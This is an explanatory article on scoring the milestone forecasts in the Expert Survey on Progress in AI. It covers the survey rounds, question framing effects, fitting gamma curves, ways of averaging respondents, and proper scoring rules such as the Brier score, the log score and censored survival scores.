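# Scoring AI researchers' milestone forecasts: calibration, Brier scores and log scores

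## What the surveys asked and what it means to score the answers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a recurring questionnaire about when AI will be able to do particular things. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016, each time inviting people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. Respondents give dates and probabilities for narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, and for the far broader milestone of machines outdoing people at everything. Ten years after the first round, a fair number of the narrow forecasts can now be checked. Checking them systematically means scoring them, which is measuring how far the stated probabilities were from what happened.

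### The four rounds

| Round | Dates of the survey | Venues where the invitees had published | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | NIPS (now NeurIPS), ICML | 352 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | the same six | 1,580 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, which went to 1,634 authors, 21% of whom replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers both the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round was by far the largest, after the survey expanded from two venues to six, but only 15% of the people with working email addresses answered, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

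AI Impacts published the fourth round only in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to square with its own figure of 2,778 for the year before. Portfolio, a Hungarian news outlet that covered the results in October 2026, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained once the authors had removed people whom they had invited by mistake. (Another survey, which Zhang and colleagues reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), went back to the 2016 respondents in 2019 and also asked about specific tasks. It does not belong to the series.)

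Portfolio also repeats the survey's caution that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the invitations come. In the 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia. This matters more here than in an ordinary opinion survey, since the questions turn out to be about what the best-funded laboratories could do.

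### The questions

Each specific task in the survey is a milestone. The 2016 questionnaire had 32 of them, ranging from playing new levels of Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down block towers with a catapult, to routinely proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. The respondents' combined forecast reached even odds after 3 years for the Angry Birds milestone and after about 43 years for the theorem-proving one. It reached even odds within ten years for 20 of the 32 milestones.

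The surveys asked about milestones in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents supplied dates for given probabilities. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a 2023 blog post, reproduces the 2016 question, which asked after how many years each task would have a 10% ("small"), 50% ("even") and 90% ("high") chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years form, respondents estimated how likely the milestone was to be feasible within ten years and within two longer spans. Grace and colleagues give these spans as 25 and 50 years for 2016, and they were usually 20 and 50 years in 2022 and 2023. In those later rounds, half of the respondents got each form and kept it throughout.

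Either way, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a probability curve to the three points, which gives the chance that the milestone is feasible by any given date, then combine respondents' curves into an aggregate forecast. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Similar people also give different dates depending on which form of the question they are asked.

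A milestone counts as "feasible" when at least one of the "best resourced labs" could build a system that does it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents are instructed to ignore whether any lab would choose to. They are therefore forecasting when a lab could build the system, not when a product or demonstration will appear. If a leading lab sets out to build a laundry-folding robot and succeeds after eight months, the milestone was already feasible on the day the project began, and perhaps well before. If nobody has built one, that may only mean that no leading lab has tried. It was sensible to ask about capability rather than commercial interest, but as a result nobody can directly observe the event whose date the respondents were estimating.

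Each curve also draws on answers from far fewer people than the total of 352 respondents. To keep the questionnaire to about 12 minutes, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent a random selection of questions. The question about beating the best human players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 was answered by 24 people. The largest group, 52 people, answered the question about a system working out the physical laws of a virtual world. The milestones in the published table averaged just under 40 respondents each, about a ninth of the sample, and an even split between the two forms of the question would leave fewer than 20 people for each form.

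The amount of noise this adds depends on how widely people disagree. If individual probabilities for a given milestone and year have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average of 38 answers has a standard error of about 5 points. In 2023 each respondent considered four of 39 tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task and, by the same calculation, a standard error of about 2 points. The oldest forecasts are the most ready to be checked, but they come from the smallest samples.

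These forecasts took little work. The welcome text in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* warns of substantial uncertainties and asks for "current best guesses". The organisers offered a reward for finishing the survey, regardless of how accurate the answers turned out to be.

### Why a score would be useful

The survey is better known for its forecast of high-level machine intelligence than for its forecasts of tasks such as laundry. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In aggregate, the 2016 respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2061. The date for a 50% chance was 2060 in the 2022 round, 2047 in 2023 and, by Portfolio's account, 2042 in 2024. (Portfolio gives 2059 for 2022, the number first published; Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint on the 2023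 round, attribute the difference to small changes in code and data cleaning.) The survey has also reached general readers through TIME (2024), which described the 2023 round in a profile of Grace.

Nobody can yet check these dates against events, but we can compare them with each other. Some respondents were asked when all occupations would be automated, and others when all tasks would be. The two questions ought to have nearly the same answer, but in 2023 the 50% date for occupations was 2116, about seventy years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. At least one set of answers must be a poor guide, but the gap doesn't show which.

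The milestones offer a different kind of evidence, because the same pool of people forecast their dates and some of those dates have passed. Grace and colleagues wrote in their paper on the 2016 round that the near-term milestones would provide evidence about the reliability of individual experts. The 2023 blog post describes accuracy on the short-term forecasts as "somewhat informative" about accuracy on the long-term ones.

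"Somewhat" seems right. A group that badly misdated tasks a few years away would give little reason to trust its date for an event decades away. A good record on poker and translation is weaker evidence in favour of trusting that date, since someone can foresee the next few years of a research programme and still have no idea where the whole field will end up. The first paper gave reasons both to doubt and to trust expert foresight. It cited Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but also noted that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware has been regular and that averaging many people's predictions improves accuracy.

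### Calibration, discrimination and two penalties

A single event cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right or wrong, but forecasts of many events can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

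A forecaster can be well calibrated but bad at ranking milestones by likelihood, or the reverse. Suppose four of ten milestones turn out to be feasible by some deadline. One forecaster gives all ten a 40% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which four to expect. A second forecaster gives 10% to the four that turn out to be feasible and 5% to the other six. He ranks them perfectly, but his probabilities are far too low, since they add up to only 0.7 expected successes when there were four.

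Calibration is also hard to judge from a small set of forecasts. If six of the 32 milestones had forecasts of 70%, and the forecaster were perfectly calibrated, three, four or five of the six would come true about four times in five, and all six about one time in eight. These odds hold only if the milestones are independent. Roughly a third of the 2016 milestones involve language, from translation to essay writing, so a single advance in language modelling could settle several at once.

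The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into one number. For each event, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), and square the difference. Then average over all *N* events:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, again averaged over events. For both scores, lower is better.

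| Probability given to what happened | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that then happens gets a penalty of 0.81 under the Brier score or 2.30 under the log score. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 or 0.69 whatever happens. The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If the event happens, lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% adds only 0.17 to the Brier penalty, which can never exceed 1, but doubles the log penalty, which has no upper limit. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that happened has an infinitely bad log score, however good their other forecasts were.

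The squaring may look arbitrary, and a plain average of the distances between probability and outcome would be simpler. It would also reward exaggeration. Suppose that an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*. The expected plain distance is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, a straight line in *p*, so that anyone who believes 70% does best by saying 100%. With squares, the expected penalty works out as

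$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes. The log score has the same property. The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), is the part of the penalty that comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no honesty or skill removes it while the true chance stays at *q*.

In the example of ten milestones, the forecaster who says 40% throughout gets a Brier score of 0.24. The forecaster who ranks the milestones perfectly but gives low probabilities gets 0.33, which is worse than saying 50% for everything. A third forecaster who said 80% for the four successes and 20% for the six failures would get 0.04.

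### Three difficulties

These formulas are harder to apply to the survey than they look, partly because some milestones have not happened yet. The 2016 aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that a machine could write a New York Times best-seller by 2049, 33 years later. If no machine can write one in 2026, the forecast is not yet wrong. We have only a lower bound on the date, which statisticians call a censored observation. Leaving out the censored milestones would bias the scores, because the remaining ones are those that came early, and even good forecasts will tend to look too late against them. One remedy is to choose a cut-off date and score the probability each curve gave by then according to whether the milestone had happened. This works, but it treats a milestone that falls a month after the cut-off exactly like one that falls forty years after it.

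Someone must then judge whether and when each milestone was met under the survey's wording. Winning the World Series of Poker is easier to judge than providing telephone banking "without annoying customers more than humans", and for both the test is whether a leading lab could have done it. The surveys have not settled which milestones have been met, since the 2022 and 2023 editions repeated the 2016 tasks "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be already achieved". With only 32 milestones, one disputed verdict can visibly change the average score. If the forecast was 80%, changing the verdict from met to unmet raises that milestone's Brier penalty from 0.04 to 0.64 and the average by about 0.02.

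A score means little without something to compare it with. The blog post's Brier score for the 2016 survey, 0.21, is better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything, but that is an easy standard to beat. A harder one is the base-rate forecast, which gives every milestone the same probability, equal to the share that were met. Its Brier score is that share multiplied by one minus the share, which is 0.24 if four milestones in ten are met and 0.09 if nine in ten are. A score of 0.21 would be slightly better than the base rate in the first case and much worse in the second. This comparison is not quite fair, though, because the base-rate forecast uses the share of milestones met, which nobody knew in 2016.

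## How three answers become a probability curve

Scoring a forecast at a given date requires a probability for that date, which respondents often did not give. In 2016 the median answers for the milestone of composing a top-forty song were a 10% chance after 5 years, 50% after 10 and 90% after 20. The chance after 7 years lies between 10% and 50%, and the survey's analysts need the fitted curves to estimate it more precisely.

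Analysts also want curves because the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions produce different kinds of points, which can only be combined through full curves, and because the fixed-years questions refer to different calendar years in each round. But as Adamczewski points out, respondents only typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves.

### Fitting one respondent

Before this stage in the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues removed about 8% of the 17,793 answers about dates. In 555 of the removed answers, the probability fell as the years went on, which is impossible if a milestone stays feasible once it is feasible. Another 117 came from people who seemed to be dividing 100% among the three dates, 568 were incomplete, and 116 had no usable number. A few respondents wrote "never", which the team entered as 100,000,000 years.

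To each remaining answer the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. The chance that the milestone is feasible within *t* years is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

where Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The analysts can adjust two numbers. The shape *k* controls how tightly the probability bunches around the middle date, and the scale *θ* stretches the whole curve to the right or squeezes it to the left. They choose the pair that makes the squared misses as small as possible in total:

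$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i - F(t_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability in the respondent's *i*-th point and *t*ᵢ is the year. This is ordinary least squares, applied to the probabilities.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. If a respondent gives the common answers of 5, 10 and 20 years, the ratio between the first two dates fixes the curve's shape. A curve through both of those points reaches 90% a little before year 18 and about 95% at year 20, where the respondent said 90%. A least-squares fit would spread this error over the three points and would not misrepresent any respondent by much.

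Adamczewski examined the fits for the 2023 data and found the typical one acceptable, but more than 15% of them extremely poor. In the poor fits, the curve tended to match two of the three answers closely and miss the other by a wide margin, and the one it missed was always the 10% or the 90% answer. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance of the milestone being reached within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%.

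This happens because least squares treats a miss of ten percentage points as equally serious wherever it falls. Moving a respondent from 90% to 99.98% adds about 0.01 to the total, and so does moving someone from 50% to 60%. But the first change turns one failure in ten into one in five thousand. Adamczewski recommends fitting by log loss instead, which means minimising

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl[p_i\ln F(t_i) + (1-p_i)\ln(1-F(t_i))\bigr]$$

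Log loss here is the log score with the respondent's own probability in place of the outcome. It penalizes a move from 90% to 99.98% about 26 times as much as a move from 50% to 60%, so the fit avoids the larger penalty. He also tried interpolated curves, which pass exactly through all three points.

The aggregate forecast hardly changed after all this. Adamczewski suggests that most of the original fits were good enough, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Part of the reason must be that each error is limited in size and averaging shrinks it further. A curve that wrongly turns 90% into near-certainty is off by at most ten percentage points, so if 15% of respondents' curves had that error at the same date, the average would move by at most 1.5 points.

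For anyone scoring individuals, though, the error is large. If the 150 years pass without the event, the respondent's log score is −ln 0.1, or 2.3, using the stated answer of 90%, but −ln 0.0002, or about 8.5, using the fitted 99.98%. (Adamczewski also reports the misfit as a 777-fold change in the odds, which would give 8.9; the difference is due to rounding.) Most of the larger penalty is for a certainty the respondent never expressed. The Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 1.00. The same problem can affect forecasts that can be scored much sooner, such as a 90% probability for a milestone five years away. The obvious precaution is to use the stated answer whenever the scoring date is one the respondent gave.

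### Averaging the curves

The published aggregate for each future year is the arithmetic mean of the heights of all respondents' curves at that year. Other ways of combining the curves are also reasonable, and the choice affects the result here.

One alternative is the median height, and another is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 10% is odds of one to nine. The geometric mean is the *n*-th root of the product of all *n* respondents' odds, which is then converted back into a probability.

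Suppose that five respondents give a milestone chances of 5%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90% by some date. The three methods produce quite different forecasts from the same answers, and different scores:

| Method | Aggregate probability | Brier score if met | Brier score if unmet | Log score if met | Log score if unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 34% | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.08 | 0.42 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.38 | 0.29 |
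| Median | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

In every case that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. In early years, most respondents give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pull the mean up. In later years, the few who still give low probabilities pull it down. The median therefore gives a more confident forecast, with more of its probability concentrated in fewer years, so it scores better when it is right and worse when it is wrong.

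Respondents who expect a milestone much later than the rest can greatly lower the mean. For the automation of all occupations, the mean curve from 2023 doesn't reach 80% until 2843. A majority of respondents think it nearly certain by 2500, but the mean cannot pass 80% while more than a fifth of them still give a probability near zero. For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so the mean falls in between, at a probability few respondents gave.

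The geometric mean of odds is attractive in theory because it is sensitive to extreme forecasts. In Adamczewski's example, two panel members give probabilities of 1% and 10%, and the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. If the first member says 0.1% instead, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds, converted to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

That sensitivity makes the method unusable with these respondents. An answer of 0% means odds of zero, and because the method multiplies the odds together, one such answer makes the whole panel's forecast 0% whatever the others think. One answer of 100% makes the forecast 100%, and if both answers are present, the result is undefined. Such answers are common. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 0% chance that all occupations would be automatable within ten years. More than a quarter gave a 100% chance when asked about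 retail salespeople within fifty years. Even when respondents avoided both numbers, their fitted curves are often indistinguishable from 0% or 100% at a given year.

One can repair the method by capping extreme answers, for example by treating answers below 1% as 1% and those above 99% as 99%. But the choice of cap then largely determines the result. Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean in this survey behaves roughly like a geometric mean of odds with caps at 10% and 90%. He thinks those caps discard a lot of information, especially when the fixed-probabilities question asks for dates at 10% and 90%.

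Averaging years instead of probabilities, by taking the mean of the years at which respondents reach a given probability, fails because a few extreme answers can dominate the result. For the automation of all occupations, the mean time to reach 50% was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. "Never" was entered as 100,000,000 years, so fewer than one such answer in a hundred is enough to produce that mean. The median avoids this problem and gives the same curve whether taken over years or over probabilities. Adamczewski prefers it for that reason, although he rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

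### A panel's score and its members' scores

Averaging can also give a panel a much better score than its members get on average, even if they have learned nothing from each other. Suppose one respondent gives a milestone a 10% chance and another gives it 90%. Their average forecast is 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. Their individual scores are 0.81 and 0.01 if it is met and swap if it isn't, so they average 0.41 either way.

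This is true of any panel. If *p̄* is the mean of the members' probabilities and *o* is the outcome, then

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(p_j - o)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(p_j - \bar p)^2$$

The panel's Brier penalty equals the average member's penalty minus the variance of the members' forecasts. In the example, that is 0.41 minus 0.16, or 0.25. The panel's advantage therefore grows as its members disagree more. If their probabilities for a milestone have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average member's score is 0.09 worse than the panel's. The log score also favours the panel, for a similar reason. In the example, it is 0.69 for the panel and 1.20 for the average member.

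The guarantee applies only to the arithmetic mean. If the milestone is met, the median forecast of the five respondents above, 10%, has a Brier score of 0.81, while their individual scores average 0.56. A panel scored by its median can therefore do worse than its average member.

Respondents in the real survey disagreed widely. In Adamczewski's combined analysis of tasks and occupations, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and a quarter put it above 60%. The narrow band around the survey's published curve can hide this disagreement, because it shows how precisely the survey measured the average. The band would get narrower with more respondents, even if they disagreed just as much.

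A good score for the aggregate forecast would be evidence that the combined opinion of AI researchers is worth consulting, but it would be little help in deciding whether to believe any particular researcher. Scoring respondents individually wouldn't help much either, because each considered only four of the narrow milestones, far too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

### Two forms of the question, two forecasts

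Respondents' beliefs are hard to represent and combine, and they also seem to depend on how the questions are asked.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers for all 32 milestones under both forms of the question. For the top-forty song, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance at 10 years. A person who believes that should also say 50% when asked for the chance within 10 years. The median answer in the fixed-years group was 27.5%, and this group reached 50% only at 20 years. For folding laundry, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 90% chance at 10 years and the fixed-years group gave 55%. (The fixed-years spans on this page are 10, 20 and 50 years, not the 10, 25 and 50 in the 2017 paper, which looks like a slip.)

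The same thing happens with broader questions. In 2016 the fixed-probabilities group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the fixed-years group gave it a 30% chance. In a regression that controlled for region, seniority, gender and citations, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities form brought a respondent's 50% date forward by a little under 30%. The gap was wider in 2023, when the forecast reached 50% at 17 years under one form and 34 under the other.

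AI Impacts says people "consistently" give later forecasts under the fixed-years form. Levermore (2023), whose blog post gave the 2016 survey its Brier score of 0.21, agrees that this is common for the narrow milestones but disputes "consistently". In a sample of ten milestones for which both groups had given an answer at ten years, he counted five with later forecasts under the fixed-years form, three with identical forecasts and two with earlier ones.

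He was wrong to count transcribing speech among the five milestones with later fixed-years forecasts. The fixed-years group gave it 65% at ten years and the fixed-probabilities group gave it 50%, so the fixed-years forecast is earlier. After this correction, the fixed-years forecasts are later for four milestones, the same for three and earlier for three, which makes his objection look stronger.

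The complete table points the other way. Comparing the two groups at ten years for all 32 milestones gives this:

| Chance at ten years, fixed-probabilities group | Milestones | Fixed-years later | Same | Fixed-years earlier | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 50% | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 10% or less | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

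(The unclear case is the Putnam mathematics competition, for which the fixed-probabilities group reached 10% only after 15 years.)

Nine of Levermore's ten milestones come from the middle row, where the pattern is weakest, and the tenth is the one exception in the bottom row. His ten include none of the thirteen on which the fixed-probabilities group was most confident, and the fixed-years forecast is later for all thirteen. If the form of the question made no difference, a split as lopsided as 22 to 4 would occur by chance about once in 1,900 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because each respondent answered about four milestones and the comparisons are not independent. Levermore is right that the effect doesn't appear for every milestone, but with so few people answering each form, some exceptions would appear even if it were universal. AI Impacts' claim holds up as a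 description of the general tendency.

The effect can change scores a good deal. If no leading lab could fold laundry to the survey's standard by the ten-year date, the fixed-probabilities answer of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and the fixed-years answer of 55% gets 0.30. If one could, the scores are 0.01 and 0.20. A run of late milestones will make the fixed-years respondents look like better forecasters, and a run of early ones will make them look worse, even though the survey assigned people to the two forms at random.

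### Which curve is the forecast?

The same survey gives at least three ten-year forecasts for the top-forty song. The fixed-probabilities median is 50% and the fixed-years median is 27.5%. The published aggregate, which averages fitted curves from both groups, reaches 50% at 11.4 years, so it must be slightly under 50% at ten. Grace and colleagues averaged the two forms because they found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which is more accurate.

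The survey's most famous number depends just as much on such choices. The original analysis of the 2023 answers put the 50% date at 2047. Adamczewski's preferred curve puts it at 2073, because it takes medians and pools the question about tasks with the one about occupations. The answers to those two questions were still far apart in the 2024 round, when the 50% date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

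The best curve to score depends on what the score is for. To judge how well researchers forecast over ten years, a scorer can use the fixed-years answers for ten years, which came due in 2026, without fitting a curve. To judge how far to trust the survey's long-range dates, a scorer should use the published method, the mean of gamma curves from both forms of the question, because it produced those dates. In either case, the scorer should choose before looking at the outcomes, because with two forms of the question and several ways to average, it would not be hard to find a combination that makes the experts look good or bad.

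The published recipe is the harder of the two to test from published numbers, because the paper's table gives only the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50% for each 2016 milestone. In early 2023, before any of the fixed-years dates had arrived, Levermore scored the fixed-probabilities medians, which come from about half of the respondents and don't use a gamma curve or a mean.

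## Scoring rules when some milestones have not happened yet

When Levermore checked the 2016 milestones in early 2023, he judged that 10 of the 32 had happened and 22 had not. The 22 are harder to score because nobody knows yet how far off their predicted dates will be. Medical statisticians have long had the same problem, called censoring, because some patients in a study are usually still alive when it ends. Most methods for scoring censored forecasts come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens.

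### Proper scoring rules

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities she believes. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probabilities gives her a worse expected score. Without this property, a good score might only show that the forecaster had learned to exploit the rule.

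The Brier score began in weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that people had argued for more than half a century about how to grade weather forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale. His version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so for a yes-or-no event it is twice the score used here. The score is strictly proper, as the formula for its expected penalty showed.

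For the log score, suppose that exactly one of several outcomes will occur. The forecaster believes that they have probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, but states *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The amount that this adds to her expected penalty is

$$\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} = -\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\ge\; -\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\right) = \sum_i q_i-\sum_i p_i = 0$$

The inequality holds because ln *x* is never greater than *x* − 1, and the two are equal only when *x* is 1. She therefore does best by stating *p* = *q* for every outcome. The proof works for any list of mutually exclusive outcomes that covers every possibility, such as "feasible in 2019", "feasible in 2020" and "not feasible by the cut-off".

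### Leaving out the unmet milestones

Scoring only the milestones that have happened makes even a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose 100 milestones all have the 2016 median answers for the top-forty song, which were 10% at 5 years, 50% at 10 and 90% at 20, and that this curve is exactly right for each of them. Linear interpolation between these points gives a probability of 14% at 5.5 years, so about 14 of the 100 will have happened by then.

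Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 14% chance, and 14 of them happen. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.12 over all 100 milestones, but 0.74 over only the 14 that happened, because the outcome was yes each time. Someone who gave every milestone a 100% chance would get a perfect 0 on those 14, despite being wrong about the other 86.

Counting early and late arrivals is misleading in a similar way. All 14 milestones arrived before their median date of ten years, so the forecasts look far too cautious even though they are perfect. This happens because early arrivals can be counted immediately, while a milestone can't be counted as late until its predicted date has passed.

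The 2016 survey shows how large this effect can be. Levermore compared its forecasts with events 5.5 years later, when only eight of the 32 milestones had reached their median dates. He judged that four of those eight had happened and four had not. None of the other 24 could count as late yet. Six of the ten milestones he judged to have happened were among these 24, so they could only count as early.

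A tally of the full table using his verdicts would have six to ten early arrivals and four to eight late ones. The ranges are wide because his table doesn't give arrival dates. If we count only the eight milestones that could have gone either way, at most four are early and at least four are late. The six extra early arrivals could easily make the respondents look too cautious, when the fairer comparison gives no sign of it. Restricting the tally introduces no bias, because it selects milestones by their predicted dates and not by their outcomes.

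Two other shortcuts fail. The first treats every unmet milestone as if it happened on the cut-off date. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) show in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that this makes the log score improper. The second uses the forecast itself to estimate the missing information. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) tested scores that do this in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. In one of their four simulated settings, several of these scores ranked the true curve last of five curves. Their own scores, which adjust for the missing information without using the forecast, ranked it first in all four settings.

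### Scoring at one cut-off date

The simplest sound method is to choose a cut-off *c* and apply the ordinary Brier score to the probability that the curve gives by then:

$$\text{Brier score at } c = \bigl(F(c)-o_c\bigr)^2$$

Here *o*<sub>c</sub> is 1 if the milestone has happened by the cut-off and 0 otherwise. Every milestone has a known outcome at that date, so none is left out and the score is proper.

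For the Angry Birds milestone, the median respondent in 2016 gave a 10% chance at 2 years, 50% at 4 and 90% at 6. Levermore judged it unmet at 5.5 years, which is three-quarters of the way from year 4 to year 6. Linear interpolation between those points gives a probability of 50% plus three-quarters of 40 points, or 80%, so the Brier penalty is 0.80², or 0.64. For winning the World Series of Poker, the median respondent gave the same three probabilities at 1, 3 and 5.5 years. Levermore judged this milestone met. The forecast probability at the 5.5-year cut-off was 90%, so the penalty is (1 − 0.90)², or 0.01.

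Survival researchers often need something more complicated, because patients join and leave a study at different times and some outcomes at year five are unknown. The standard remedy, which Graf and colleagues proposed in 1999, gives extra weight to patients whose chances of staying under observation were similar to those of patients who dropped out. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the weighted score is proper if dropping out is unrelated to patients' characteristics and the weights are correct. Otherwise, a false forecast can score better than the true one. In the paper's example, where lower is better, the false forecast scores 0.204 and the true one 0.220.

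The survey doesn't need these weights because, as Jonkers and colleagues point out, a cut-off fixed by design requires no such adjustment. Zobolas and colleagues warn that the weighted Brier score can become improper when a study ends before some events have happened. But the bias arises because their formula drops cases that have neither an event nor a recorded end of observation. If the scorer marks each milestone as met or unmet on the same date, every milestone stays in the sum and this bias doesn't arise.

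Pooling several rounds of the survey needs a little more care because the rounds differ in age. By October 2026 the 2016 forecasts were ten years old and the 2023 forecasts only three. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) recommends using the plain Brier score for each case as long as its outcome is known, and removing the case after its own cut-off. A three-year comparison could then use both rounds, and a five-year comparison only the 2016 round. This doesn't reintroduce the bias from leaving out unmet milestones, because forecasts are removed based on their age, regardless of outcome.

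The main weakness of a single cut-off is that it ignores most of the forecast curve. Suppose a forecaster gave the poker milestone a 10% chance at 5 years and a 90% chance at 5.5. He would get the same penalty of 0.01 as the survey's respondents, although his forecast kept the chance at 10% or less for years after the milestone was met. The penalty also depends on which date the scorer picks. If Angry Birds was unmet throughout, its penalty was 0.25 at 4 years, 0.64 at 5.5 and 0.81 at 6.

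### Scoring every date up to the cut-off

A scorer can use more of the curve by calculating the Brier penalty at every date up to the cut-off and averaging:

$$\text{integrated Brier score} = \frac{1}{c}\int_0^c \bigl(F(t)-o_t\bigr)^2\,dt$$

The outcome *o*<sub>t</sub> is 0 until the milestone happens and 1 from then on. Before the milestone happens, the score penalises *F*(*t*), the probability the forecaster gave to its happening by time *t*. Afterwards, it penalises the remaining probability, 1 − *F*(*t*). If the milestone has not happened by the cut-off *c*, only the first penalty applies, and the score is the integral of *F*(*t*)² from 0 to *c*.

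This calculation needs a date for the poker milestone, which Levermore doesn't give. The program Pluribus beat professional players at six-player poker in 2019, so the middle of that year, about 3.1 years after the survey, is a reasonable choice. With straight lines starting from 0% on the survey date, the average penalty up to 5.5 years is 0.09 for poker and 0.16 for Angry Birds. The rival who thought poker very unlikely until the fifth year now gets 0.32 for poker, more than three times the respondents' penalty.

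The penalties for the survey's two milestones differ much less than they did at the single cut-off, where they were 0.01 and 0.64. The Angry Birds forecast scored badly only towards the end of the period. In the first two years it gave the milestone less than a 10% chance, and the milestone had not happened by then.

Forecasters in other fields use a close relative, the continuous ranked probability score. Gneiting and Raftery describe it as the integral of the Brier scores at all possible thresholds. For a waiting time, that means all dates, with no upper limit:

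$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^{\infty}\bigl(F(t)-o_t\bigr)^2\,dt$$

Nobody can calculate the full ranked score for an unmet milestone, because the later outcomes are unknown. The version that stops at *c* is the integrated Brier score multiplied by *c*, which puts it in years and makes it easier to interpret. It is 0.47 years for poker and 0.86 years for Angry Birds. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the full score is the number of years by which that date is wrong.

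The score up to a fixed date is proper because a sum of proper scores is proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives the stricter result that only a curve that is right all the way up to the horizon gets the best expected score.

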